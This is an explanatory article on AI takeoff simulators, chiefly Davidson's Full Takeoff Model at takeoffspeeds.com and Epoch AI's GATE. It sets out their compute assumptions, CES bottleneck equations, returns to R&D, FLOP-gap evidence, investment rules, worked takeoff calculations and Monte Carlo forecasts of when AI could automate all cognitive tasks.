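# Interactive simulators of AI takeoff and AI-driven growth: takeoffspeeds.com, GATE and their successors

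## What the simulators compute and the ideas they rest on

An AI takeoff simulator is a model on a public web page that estimates how fast artificial intelligence might improve, how much human work it could take over, and how that would affect economic output. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period from when AI matters a good deal to the economy to when it can do essentially all the work people do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, produced the two best-known simulators. In 2023 it built the playground at takeoffspeeds.com for a model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. In 2025 it published the sandbox for GATE, its own Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model.

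The user sets a simulator's inputs, runs the model and reads the results. Some inputs are familiar economic quantities, such as population growth or how fast equipment wears out. Others have never been measured, such as the computation needed to train an AI that could do every job. On takeoffspeeds.com, the results are graphs of the main variables and tables that summarise them, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The graphs show computing power, the share of tasks that AI can do and gross world product (GWP, the world's total yearly output), year by year.

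A simulator's output is conditional on its inputs and equations. In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as "conditional forecasts", distinct from its own view of the future, and puts more trust in the model's general behaviour than in its numbers. Users can change an input they think is wrong but usually can't change an equation, so it helps to know what the equations are.

### Counting computation

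A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Computing speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second. Because FLOP counts are very large, forecasters use orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so going from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP is an increase of two OOMs.

Training compute is the computation used to make an AI model, and runtime compute, or inference compute, is the computation used to run it. Epoch's paper *GATE* (2025) treats training as a fixed cost, since the trained model can be run in any number of copies, and runtime compute as a cost that recurs with each use. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP and running one copy would take 10^16 FLOP per second. A working year of 250 eight-hour days has 7.2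 million seconds, so one AI worker would need about 7 × 10^22 FLOP a year. The compute used for the training run could therefore run about 14 trillion AI workers for a year.

Training compute and runtime compute can partly substitute for each other. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Under GATE's default setting, 100 times more runtime compute can replace 10 times more training compute, up to a limit.

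Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer spends $100 million on a training run and each dollar buys 10^17 FLOP, the run uses 10^25 FLOP. A few years later the budget is $300 million, a dollar buys twice as much, and better algorithms reach the same performance with a quarter of the operations. The new run uses 6 × 10^25 physical FLOP but counts as 2.4 × 10^26 effective FLOP, 24 times the first run, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put the growth in effective compute of the largest training runs over the previous decade at roughly 1 OOM a year. About 0.5 OOMs of that came from higher spending, 0.4 from better algorithms and only 0.1 from cheaper computation.

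A single number therefore stands for everything that makes an AI more capable. This assumes that some amount of computation, however large, would have been enough to train a fully capable AI with 2020 methods, and that later discoveries only reduce the amount needed. In *GATE*, Epoch concedes that this approach leaves out data and ignores the possibility that an algorithm may help more at one scale than at another, but argues that few other factors are as good at predicting progress in large-scale forecasts.

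### From investment to output and back

Both simulators run the same loop. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms, all of which raise effective compute. Part of the effective compute goes into training, which determines which tasks AI can do. The rest runs the trained AI, which determines how many AI workers there are for each of those tasks. More workers produce more output, which leaves more to invest.

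The models order all tasks from easiest to hardest and assign each one the amount of effective compute needed to train an AI that can do it. Davidson's best guess is that an AI trained with 10^32 effective FLOP could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and one trained with 10^36 could do all of them. The higher figure is called the training requirement, and the distance between the two, here four OOMs, is called the FLOP gap. The models don't have to identify individual tasks, and GATE doesn't specify which ones are automated first.

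In Davidson's model, AI feeds back into research by doing a growing part of the work alongside people. GATE's research equations take only money as input, so AI speeds up research by making the economy larger and further investment more worthwhile.

### Bottlenecks and the CES function

How much does output rise when AI can do a third of all tasks almost for free? The answer depends on whether plenty of one kind of work makes up for scarcity of another. The models handle this with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. In GATE it adds up labour over all tasks like this:

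T = ( ∫ T_i^ρ di )^(1/ρ)

Here T_i is the labour, human or artificial, on task i, and T is the total effective labour. The formula raises the labour on each task to the power ρ, averages the results over the tasks, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. The substitution parameter ρ would be 1 if any task could fully replace any other. When ρ is negative, the tasks complement each other, and the more negative it is, the more the task with the least labour limits the total. GATE allows only negative values of ρ.

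In Epoch AI's example, ρ = −0.5 and every task starts with one unit of labour. Labour on a third of the tasks then becomes unlimited. An infinite number to the power −0.5 is zero, so those tasks drop out of the average, which falls from 1 to 2/3. Raising this to the power 1/ρ = −2 gives (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25, so the total only rises by a factor of 2.25. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in labour on those tasks, which gives 1.68. A hundredfold increase gives 2.04.

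The 2.25 is the rise in effective labour, although Epoch's documentation describes it as a rise in total output. GATE combines effective labour with buildings and machinery to calculate output. With buildings and machinery held constant and the default settings for capital, GWP would rise about 1.7-fold.

This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When some activities become far more productive and others do not, the ones that lag limit total output and take a growing share of spending because they are now relatively scarce. In the example with a hundredfold increase, the automated third of tasks would account for a little under 5% of labour's total pay in a competitive market, down from 33%.

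If workers from the automated third of tasks move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1.5 times as much labour and total output rises 3.4-fold. Davidson's general formula for this kind of reallocation is that automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.5, automating half of the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. The lower end applies when AI only matches the human labour on each remaining task, and the upper end when AI labour is unlimited. As x approaches 1, the upper limit grows without bound, which is why the last few tasks matter so much in every simulator of this kind.

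The value of ρ is poorly known. Davidson describes the evidence behind his −0.5 as only weakly relevant. GATE uses a default of −0.65, which Epoch interpolates from economy-wide estimates of substitution, and a plausible range of −0.2 to −5. In the same example, with unlimited labour on a third of tasks and no workers moving to the others, effective labour is multiplied by 7.6 at −0.2 and by 1.08 at −5.

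### Returns to research

Chips and algorithms improve because people pay for research, and the models describe this with one equation, which they apply to hardware and software separately:

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

S is the efficiency reached so far and I is the research input. The constant θ sets the scale so that the model starts from today's rate of progress. The exponent φ, if positive, makes each improvement harder than the last, because researchers have already found the easy ideas. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. *GATE* traces the equation to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies, and to Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who applied it to particular technologies in 2020.

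What matters most is the ratio λ/φ. Suppose research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so S^(−φ) · I^λ has to be constant too, and that happens only if φ times the growth of S equals λ times the growth of I. Efficiency therefore grows λ/φ times as fast as research input. Put differently, each doubling of input brings λ/φ doublings of efficiency, which is why the ratio bears the name "returns to R&D". (Under steady growth the yearly input and the cumulative total rise at the same rate, so it makes no difference which of them doubles.)

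For software, both models use a return of 1.25, so each doubling of research input multiplies efficiency by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. For hardware, the return is 5.2 in GATE and about 5 in Davidson's report. At 5.2, each doubling multiplies computation per dollar by 2^5.2, or about 37. But Davidson estimates that cumulative hardware research spending has recently grown by only about 5% a year, a rate at which it doubles every 14 years.

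A return above 1 takes on a special meaning once AI does the research. Suppose a fixed stock of chips runs AI researchers, and nothing else limits their work. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many researchers, so I rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = constant · S^(λ−φ)

If λ/φ is above 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement speeds up the next. If the ratio is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, growth fades. How quickly growth speeds up or fades also depends on the size of λ. With a ratio of 1.25 and λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%. With the same ratio and λ = 0.14, the value GATE uses for research spending, each doubling raises it by 2%, and the acceleration would take a very long time to show.

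The threshold matters more for software than for hardware because a better algorithm gets more out of every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design helps only after someone has built the chips. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that speeds itself up through software alone. Whether the actual return is above 1 is still unclear, since the studies that Epoch AI relies on found values between 0.5 and 3, depending on the kind of software. GATE also caps efficiency, by default at 10,000 times the 2025 level for software, so progress cannot keep accelerating indefinitely even if the return is well above 1.

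### Where the training requirement comes from

Researchers were using computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive long before the simulators existed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own simulator, recounts this history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, compared computers with the number of operations the brain performs per second. In 1988 he expected human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. In her 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and biological evolution as reference points. She also converted expected algorithmic progress into additional compute, and arrived at a median date of 2050.

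Davidson and Epoch both took their training requirements from Cotra. GATE's default is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, with a plausible range from 10^33 to 10^41, and Epoch counts this among the inputs that affect the results most. The economic half of the simulators draws on other sources. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical companion to Davidson's report, names the work of the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who modelled growth as the step-by-step automation of tasks, with growth limited by the tasks people still do.

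Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) modelled compute but not the wider economy. Users could adjust investment in training, the price of computation, algorithmic progress and the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect would rival the industrial revolution. Epoch estimated this last input from how language models improve with scale, rather than from a comparison with the brain. It extrapolated to the point where a judge would need a very long text to tell a model's scientific writing from an expert's. As *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* points out, passing such a test is sufficient but not necessary for transformative AI, so the estimate is an upper bound on the compute required. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the tool gave a median date of 2036 at its release in May 2023, and 2029 after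 Epoch revised several inputs and the treatment of the upper bound. The same post reports that superforecasters in XPT, a forecasting tournament, put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75% when asked directly, but the tool gave 53% when it used their estimates for some of the inputs. Epoch switched off the interactive controls in March 2024, though the code is still available.

In that calculator, investment, hardware and algorithms follow their past trends, within limits, regardless of what AI can already do. Even an AI that could perform half of all research would not make the next one arrive sooner. A takeoff simulator adds this effect. In Davidson's simulations, AI's own contribution to research and the wider economy shortens the time it takes to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% by a factor of about 2.5.

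## The equations behind takeoffspeeds.com

The factor of 2.5 comes from the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), which runs behind takeoffspeeds.com. Epoch AI coded the model to Davidson's design and ran the simulations for his report. In January 2023 Davidson posted a draft of the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, with a link to the playground. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published the report that June. The code is in Epoch AI's public repository *Full Takeoff Model* and reads its inputs from a spreadsheet that anyone can copy and edit.

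Davidson wanted to know how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. In *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of his report, he explains that a short gap would give researchers little time to study AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, and would give governments fewer warnings. Progress would also have less time to spread, so a single developer would be more likely to end up far ahead.

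### What counts as automating a task

A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. Working out where a pipe is blocked is a cognitive task for a plumber, but tightening the joint is not. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. In his sense, AI can do 20% of tasks if people earned 20% of all pay that year from the tasks it can do.

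AI counts as able to "readily" perform a task if businesses would profit from changing their software and workflows to use AI for it, and could make the changes within a year if they made this a priority. To readily automate the task, AI also needs enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI could readily automate email writing only once it could write more than a billion equally useful ones a day.

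Both ends of the takeoff describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Davidson values the 20% milestone at about $10 trillion a year. GWP is roughly $100 trillion, workers receive about half of it, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion. He concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

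### One step of the simulation

The FTM repeats the same calculations at each time step. A step starts with a stock of physical capital (buildings and machines), a workforce, a quantity of effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do. These are the inputs to three production functions, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists as goods and services, hardware research and software research. All three are CES functions, so the scarcest kind of work limits output.

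The function for goods and services has two layers. Without its scaling constants, it looks like this in outline:

N = ( average over cognitive tasks of (L_i + C_i)^(−0.5) )^(−2)

Y = TFP · ( a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·N^ρ )^(1/ρ)

L_i is the number of people working on task i. C_i is the number of workers AI replaces on that task, and it stays at zero until AI can do the task. N is the total amount of cognitive work, K is capital, a is capital's share of the work, and Y is GWP. TFP, or total factor productivity, measures how much the economy produces from a given amount of capital and work.

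Capital does a fixed part of the work that neither people nor AI can take over, so AI alone can't raise output without limit. If AI labour becomes unlimited on every cognitive task, the N term drops out because ρ is negative, and output stops at a^(1/ρ) times its starting level. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guesses that this ceiling is about sixfold, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 if capital's share is one half. The long report gives a ceiling of about fourfold, which corresponds to −0.5 at the same share. He calls his numbers here a "wild guess".

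Hardware research has the same structure but a much higher ceiling, about a hundredfold. Davidson explains the difference by imagining billions of digital copies of the smartest people, thinking at 100 times normal speed. He expects they could speed up research a great deal, but couldn't increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much with today's technology and equipment. In software research, the computers used for experiments take the place of capital, so a laboratory with millions of AI researchers might still have to wait for a free chip to test their ideas.

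Rules determine how much capital, labour and compute goes to each of the three activities. The number of people in hardware and software research grows at set rates, and the share of the world's compute that runs AI researchers rises until it reaches a limit. Within each activity, people leave automated tasks immediately and move to tasks that AI can't yet do. Davidson acknowledges that retraining and changing jobs would take time, which would slow progress.

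The workforce and TFP also grow at set rates. Without AI, these would give GWP growth of about 3% a year. AI cannot raise TFP, because AI researchers in the FTM work only on chips and AI software. If AI found a better way to grow wheat, that would not appear in the results. Output does go back into investment, so a larger economy builds more machines and buys more chips for the next step.

The other two functions produce research, which the program adds to a running total. Hardware efficiency grows about 5 times as fast as that total and software efficiency about 1.25 times as fast. These multiples are the returns to R&D. AI multiplies the research that people and equipment do, so if rising investment doubles that research and AI doubles it again, research input is four times as large.

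The full version assumes that ten researchers working for ten years achieve more than a hundred working for one, because large teams duplicate each other's work. It includes a delay before better chip designs reach the market, since manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade their factories. It also caps both kinds of efficiency, and returns worsen as each approaches its cap.

Once hardware and software have improved, the program multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and the dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run. In the next step, AI can do every task whose training threshold this run has passed, provided there is enough runtime compute to replace the people who do the task. At Davidson's best-guess settings, the runtime requirement rarely matters, because anyone with enough compute to train such an AI has enough to run an enormous number of copies.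 Research tasks have somewhat lower thresholds than the rest of the economy. By the time AI could automate 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already have automated 40% of the tasks in AI research.

Spare runtime compute can also make up for a training run that is too small. In Davidson's example, full automation requires a training run of 10^36 effective FLOP, but the largest run so far used 10^34. There is enough compute to run 100 billion of the AIs that a 10^36 run would produce. Using all of it to let the weaker AI think longer about each problem might give the output of 1 billion of the stronger ones. He thinks this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more. In the best-guess scenario, it brings full automation forward by about five years.

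### The training requirement and the FLOP gap

Davidson's best guess for the training requirement, 10^36 FLOP, starts from Cotra's biological anchors report. Her median for transformative AI was 10^35, and he adds one order of magnitude because AI that can do every cognitive task should be harder to build. The estimate is for researchers in 2020 who have two to five years to experiment with that much computing power.

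When Epoch AI announced the website, it described this input in "2022 FLOP", which implies 2022 algorithms, whereas Davidson's report uses 2020 algorithms. Davidson assumes that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, so two years of progress is a factor of about 1.7, or a quarter of an OOM. This difference is small compared with the range of Cotra's own estimates, which span many OOMs.

The training requirement sets the end of the takeoff, and the FLOP gap of four orders of magnitude then sets its beginning. Davidson interpolates for the tasks in between. No one has observed either point, so he collected eight pieces of indirect evidence about the size of the gap and gave each a weight from 1 to 5.

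| Evidence | What Davidson infers | Gap (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | The gap can't be larger than the distance from the largest run in 2022, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to 10^36 | At most 12 | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Doing 20% of tasks probably takes more than 10^27 FLOP | At most 9 | 3 |
| Length of tasks in training | Some tasks may need training on problems that take a month, others on problems that take seconds | More than 5 | 2 |
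| Differences between domains | AI finds some kinds of task far easier than others | About 5 | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | Two more jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might cover the range | About 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains | About 3 | 2 |
| Human brains | People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests | 2 to 3 | 3 |
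| Difficulty of partial automation | Firms may struggle to use AI for part of a job until it can do nearly all of it | Smaller | 4 |

The estimate for differences between domains comes from work by Lukas Finnveden, who extrapolated the trend in language models' benchmark scores. He projected that the models would exceed 90% on the easiest benchmark 4 to 5 OOMs before the hardest. Davidson cuts this to about 3, partly because one of the benchmarks closely resembles what the models do in training, and partly because newer methods get more out of each increase in compute. He then adds 2 OOMs as his own rough allowance for real jobs varying more than benchmarks, which gives 5.

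The brain-size estimate starts from studies suggesting that a brain 10% larger gives about 4.5 more IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 successive 10% increases, which would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson calls this extrapolating "heroically", since no human brain is anywhere near ten times the usual size. He assumes that a ten times larger AI model would gain as much. That model would also need ten times as much data, so training it would take 100 times as much compute, or 2 OOMs.

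These two lines of evidence conflict on whether intelligence works like a single scale. If it does, a modest increase in compute might take AI from the bottom of the human range to the top, and the gap would be 1 to 3 OOMs. But a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do. If AI is similarly lopsided, it could automate the tasks that suit it long before the rest, and the gap would be 5 OOMs or more. Davidson's estimate of 4 OOMs is a compromise between the two views, and he wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1 to 8.

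The gap also depends on the training requirement. Davidson would expect a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs if 10^30 FLOP were enough for full automation, since existing AI would already be close, and 5 to 6 OOMs if it took 10^38 or more. Someone who lowers the requirement on the website but leaves the gap at 4 OOMs therefore gets a scenario that Davidson considers unlikely.

### When investors "wake up"

Spending grows at one set of rates until people notice how much AI could be worth, and at higher rates afterwards. This "wake-up", as Davidson calls it, happens when AI could readily automate a certain share of cognitive tasks, 6% in the main text of his summary and 3% in one of its footnotes. If 20% of tasks are worth $10 trillion a year, these shares are worth about $3 trillion and $1.5 trillion a year. Davidson expects a sudden change because AI could add trillions of dollars a year to the economy,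 while investment in AI hardware and software was only tens of billions when he wrote.

Before the wake-up, the labour and capital in hardware research grow by about 4% a year and the labour in software research by about 20%. Afterwards these rules apply:

| Input | Growth after the wake-up | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI computation | Doubles about every 3 years | A fixed share of GWP |
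| Share of the world's AI compute in the largest training run | About threefold a year | About 10% |
| Hardware research | 17% a year | 1% of GWP |
| Software research | 25% a year | A fixed share of GWP |
| Share of compute running AI software researchers | Rises quickly | About 20% |

The model separately caps spending on any one training run at about 1% of GWP, though in most simulations AI can do every task before a run gets that expensive.

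To forecast world spending on computation, Davidson looked at evidence of roughly how fast an industry can grow when demand surges: recent growth in semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the speed at which countries expanded munitions production in wartime. For spending on hardware research, he used its past growth, growth in other fields of research, and US spending on defence and space research after the Second World War. He says the hardware research forecast feels a little slow, because spending might more than double at once before settling into steady growth. But he doubts that the field could use that much extra money well.

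The largest training run can also use a bigger share of existing chips, which is much quicker than making more of them. Davidson estimated that this share had room to grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude when he was writing, but would have room for only 1 to 2 by 2030, because developers would have used up some of it. If AI turns out to be easy to develop, takeoff starts while much of this room is left, so it goes faster.

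After the wake-up, the growth rate of cumulative hardware research rises slowly. If the world has spent $100 billion on it so far and spends another $5 billion this year, the total grows by 5%. When annual spending starts growing by 17% a year, the total still includes all the earlier spending, so its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. FLOP per dollar therefore doubles about every three years at first, and would double every 0.8 years only if the total grew by 17% a year.

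Davidson's return of 1.25 for software depends on an assumption that he calls conservative. He follows Cotra in assuming that algorithms for the relevant kind of AI double in efficiency every 2.5 years, although measurements in particular areas of AI suggest every one to two years. A 2.5-year doubling is growth of 28% a year. With a return of 1.25, that implies cumulative research spending growing by about 22% a year. If efficiency doubled every one to two years with the same spending, the return would be between 1.6 and 3.1. Davidson estimates that a more aggressive assumption would bring full automation two to five years closer and shorten the takeoff.

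All of this investment follows set rules, so no company in the model weighs the cost of a training run against the revenue it expects. After the wake-up, research spending grows at the same rate whether or not AI products are profitable, and investors who expect full automation in five years cannot act on that expectation. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky" and lists the missing incentives among the model's limitations. The economy affects spending only through its size. If GWP growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster.

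The wake-up comes before AI reaches 20% of tasks, so the slower rates mostly affect when the takeoff begins. The rates after the wake-up determine how long the takeoff lasts.

### Working out a takeoff by hand

The length of the takeoff can be roughly estimated by hand from the default values. It is the FLOP gap divided by the yearly growth in the largest run's effective compute. Effective compute is a product, so the growth rates of its factors add. Davidson uses continuous growth rates, which can be converted to OOMs a year by dividing by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10).

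The following growth rates exclude AI's own contribution. Software research growing by 25% a year, with a return of 1.25, improves software efficiency by 31% a year, or 0.13 OOMs. World spending on computation doubles every three years, which is 0.10 OOMs a year. Cumulative hardware research grows about 1.85-fold over the first eight years after the wake-up. With a return of 5, this raises FLOP per dollar by a factor of 1.85^5, or about 22, which is 1.3 OOMs in eight years, or 0.17 a year.

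Together these give 0.40 OOMs a year. The largest run's growing share of the world's chips supplies another OOM early in the takeoff, leaving three OOMs for everything else. Three divided by 0.40 is 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to 8. (His summary describes the share as growing threefold a year and also by 72% a year, which is only about twofold, but it gains an OOM in two to three years either way.)

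The one-off gain from using more of the world's chips matters more when the gap is small. With a gap of 2 OOMs, that gain covers one of them, and the takeoff takes two to three years. Halving the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 therefore cuts the time by more than half. Under Cotra's projections in the biological anchors report, which include no surge of investment, crossing 4 OOMs would take 11 to 15 years.

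The next calculation includes AI's help with the research. As people move to the tasks AI can't do, the time needed shrinks in proportion to the share of tasks left to them. This is the lower end of Davidson's formula for reallocated labour. Suppose each order of magnitude of the gap adds 20 percentage points of automation and would take two years without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Average share left to people | Time for this OOM |
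|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 70% | 1.4 years |
| 40% to 60% | 50% | 1.0 years |
| 60% to 80% | 30% | 0.6 years |
| 80% to 100% | 10% | 0.2 years |

The total is 3.2 years instead of 8, the same factor of 2.5 as in the simulations. The last order of magnitude takes about ten weeks, so most of the time passes while AI can do less than 60% of tasks.

Davidson found the match with the full simulation striking, but some of it is probably luck. The rule leaves out the extra boost when AI workers greatly outnumber the people they replaced, which would shorten the takeoff, and the way each improvement in chips or algorithms makes the next one harder, which would lengthen it. It also assumes that spending speeds up as much as research does, whereas in the FTM spending grows faster only when the economy does.

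In the FTM's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years without AI's contribution and about 5 years with it. Both takeoffs are longer than in the hand calculation because the FTM includes bottlenecks that the hand calculation leaves out.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, also reach about three years, but from different inputs. They use a gap of 3.5 OOMs and growth of 1.3 OOMs a year. Better algorithms supply 0.8 of that growth, higher spending 0.3 and cheaper computation 0.2. The 0.8 is double the previous decade's pace of 0.4 OOMs a year, to allow for AI's help. In the hand calculation, algorithms supply only 0.13 OOMs a year before AI speeds up the research. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on whether algorithms for fully capable AI improve as fast as those measured in narrower areas or as slowly as the default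 setting assumes.

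## Settings and results of the takeoffspeeds.com playground

Anyone can test that dependence by changing the default on takeoffspeeds.com and rerunning the model. Epoch AI built the site, which contains the playground, a description of the equations, and reports on four larger analyses. A playground run turns one set of inputs into one possible future, with a single date for each milestone. The probabilities people quote from the site come from the reports, for which Epoch ran the model thousands of times.

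### Inputs

Some inputs determine how much effective compute AI needs before it can do 20% or 100% of cognitive tasks. Others control how fast people increase spending on chips and research, how quickly improvements get harder to find, how much the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest, and how much compute a trained AI uses. The site also gives Davidson's reasons for his preferred values.

Davidson chose three values for each input. His best guess is the default, the "conservative" value makes takeoff slower, and the "aggressive" value makes it faster. These labels refer to the length of the takeoff and can mislead anyone who mainly cares about when it ends. A narrow FLOP gap counts as aggressive, for example, although it delays AGI. (AGI here means AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks.)

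The table lists the main defaults. For the training requirement and the FLOP gap, it also gives the low and high values from Davidson's published scenarios. The low and high values for the other inputs are in the spreadsheet that the program reads.

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^36 effective FLOP (low 10^33, high 10^39) |
| FLOP gap | 4 OOMs (low 3, high 6) |
| Compute to run one copy of an AGI | 10^16 FLOP per second |
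| Share of tasks AI can do when investors wake up | 6% |
| Returns to hardware research | About 5 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 |
| Substitution parameter for cognitive tasks | −0.5 |
| World spending on AI computation after the wake-up | Doubles about every 3 years |
| Largest share of the world's AI compute in one training run | About 10% |
| Largest share of compute running AI software researchers | About 20% |

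### What one run shows

In a run at the default settings, AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks in 2044, at the end of the five-year takeoff.

The playground's graphs continue past that date. As AGI approaches, the yellow line for hardware gets steeper and the green line for software goes "almost vertical", as Davidson puts it in his report for Open Philanthropy. By then there is enough compute to run enough AI researchers to increase the work going into software more than tenfold. Davidson expects the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI to take a month or less. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to follow within a year unless developers deliberately slow down. He says this might not happen if improvements have become much harder to find by then, if researchers have to wait months for training runs to finish,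 or if AGI takes less than 10^28 FLOP to train, in which case there may be too little compute to run many copies of it.

Davidson published three scenarios with different training requirements and set them beside dates from Cotra's biological anchors framework.

| Training requirement | FLOP gap | Effective compute for 20% of tasks | Year in biological anchors | Year in the FTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
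| 10^33 | 3 OOMs | 10^30 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 OOMs | 10^32 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 OOMs | 10^33 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement a thousandfold, from 10^36 to 10^39, delays full automation by six years in the FTM and transformative AI by 12 years under biological anchors. Much of the difference arises because AI that can do 20% of tasks takes only ten times more compute in the hardest scenario than in the middle one, so it starts to help with research only a little later. Biological anchors does not include this help. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference between the two methods' dates to it, and about two more to faster growth in spending on training runs. Other features of the FTM make its dates later. The FTM's dates also refer to a more demanding milestone than Cotra's, so the true difference is larger than the table suggests.

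The scenarios change the requirement and the gap together, but a playground user can change either one alone. If the requirement stays at 10^36 effective FLOP and the gap shrinks from 4 OOMs to 2, AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 10^34 effective FLOP instead of 10^32. AI then starts helping with research later and AGI arrives later, but the takeoff is much shorter. In the hand calculation, which leaves out AI's help, it falls from about eight years to two or three. Widening the gap makes AGI arrive earlier and the takeoff last longer. Davidson concludes that avoiding AGI until 2060 probably requires both a high training requirement and a narrow gap.

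Lowering the requirement alone mostly saves time before the takeoff begins. At the default settings, developers have to scale up 7.5 OOMs from the largest training run of 2022 to reach the start of the takeoff, and another four to reach the end. With a requirement of 10^33 and the same gap, they reach the start after 4.5 OOMs, which is 40% less, but still have four to go. The takeoff also goes somewhat faster, because developers have more room left to raise the largest run's share of the world's chips.

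### Ten thousand runs

These runs don't show how likely their inputs are, so Epoch also did a Monte Carlo analysis. It ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing every input at random from Davidson's range for it. The share of runs in which an event occurs is its probability, if the ranges reflect what one believes.

According to Davidson's report, half of the draws for most inputs fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The instructions in Epoch AI's code repository instead treat the low and high values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put one draw in ten outside the range. The median is the best guess in both versions, but the extremes would differ.

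The training requirement comes from Cotra's distribution, which Davidson moved up by one order of magnitude, as he did his best guess. He also cut from 10% to 4% the chance that AGI needs more compute than evolution used.

The inputs are also correlated. If spending on software research grows fast in a run, spending on hardware research usually does too. A high training requirement tends to come with a wide FLOP gap and slower growth in investment. Davidson thinks he made these correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extremes, although keeping every draw within its range has the opposite effect.

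Some combinations of inputs contradict what is known about current AI. For example, if the training requirement is 10^30 FLOP and the gap is 6 OOMs, AI trained with 10^24 FLOP could do 20% of tasks, and developers had passed 10^24 FLOP by 2022. The program therefore redraws every input except the training requirement whenever the inputs imply that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

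Epoch also ran the analysis with a more aggressive training requirement distribution, whose median is about 10^31. The results of both analyses are below.

| Percentile | Full automation, main analysis | Takeoff in years, main analysis | Full automation, aggressive analysis | Takeoff in years, aggressive analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 0.3 | 2024.8 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 2027.0 | 0.5 |
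| 20% | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2028.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 2033.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 2044.1 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054.9 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 28.0 | 2100 or later | 20.0 |

The site has two sets of headline figures. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, conditional on AGI before 2100. *Monte Carlo analysis*, the page with the full results, gives 2043 and 2.9 years, the same as Davidson's report. Most likely, Epoch reran the analysis and left the older numbers in the description. The difference is small compared with the spread across runs, which for the middle 80% is a takeoff of ten months to more than 12 years.

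In 89% of the runs, AI becomes able to automate all cognitive tasks before 2100. The takeoff figures exclude the other 11%. Those runs probably tend to have high requirements and wide gaps, so including them would make the typical takeoff longer.

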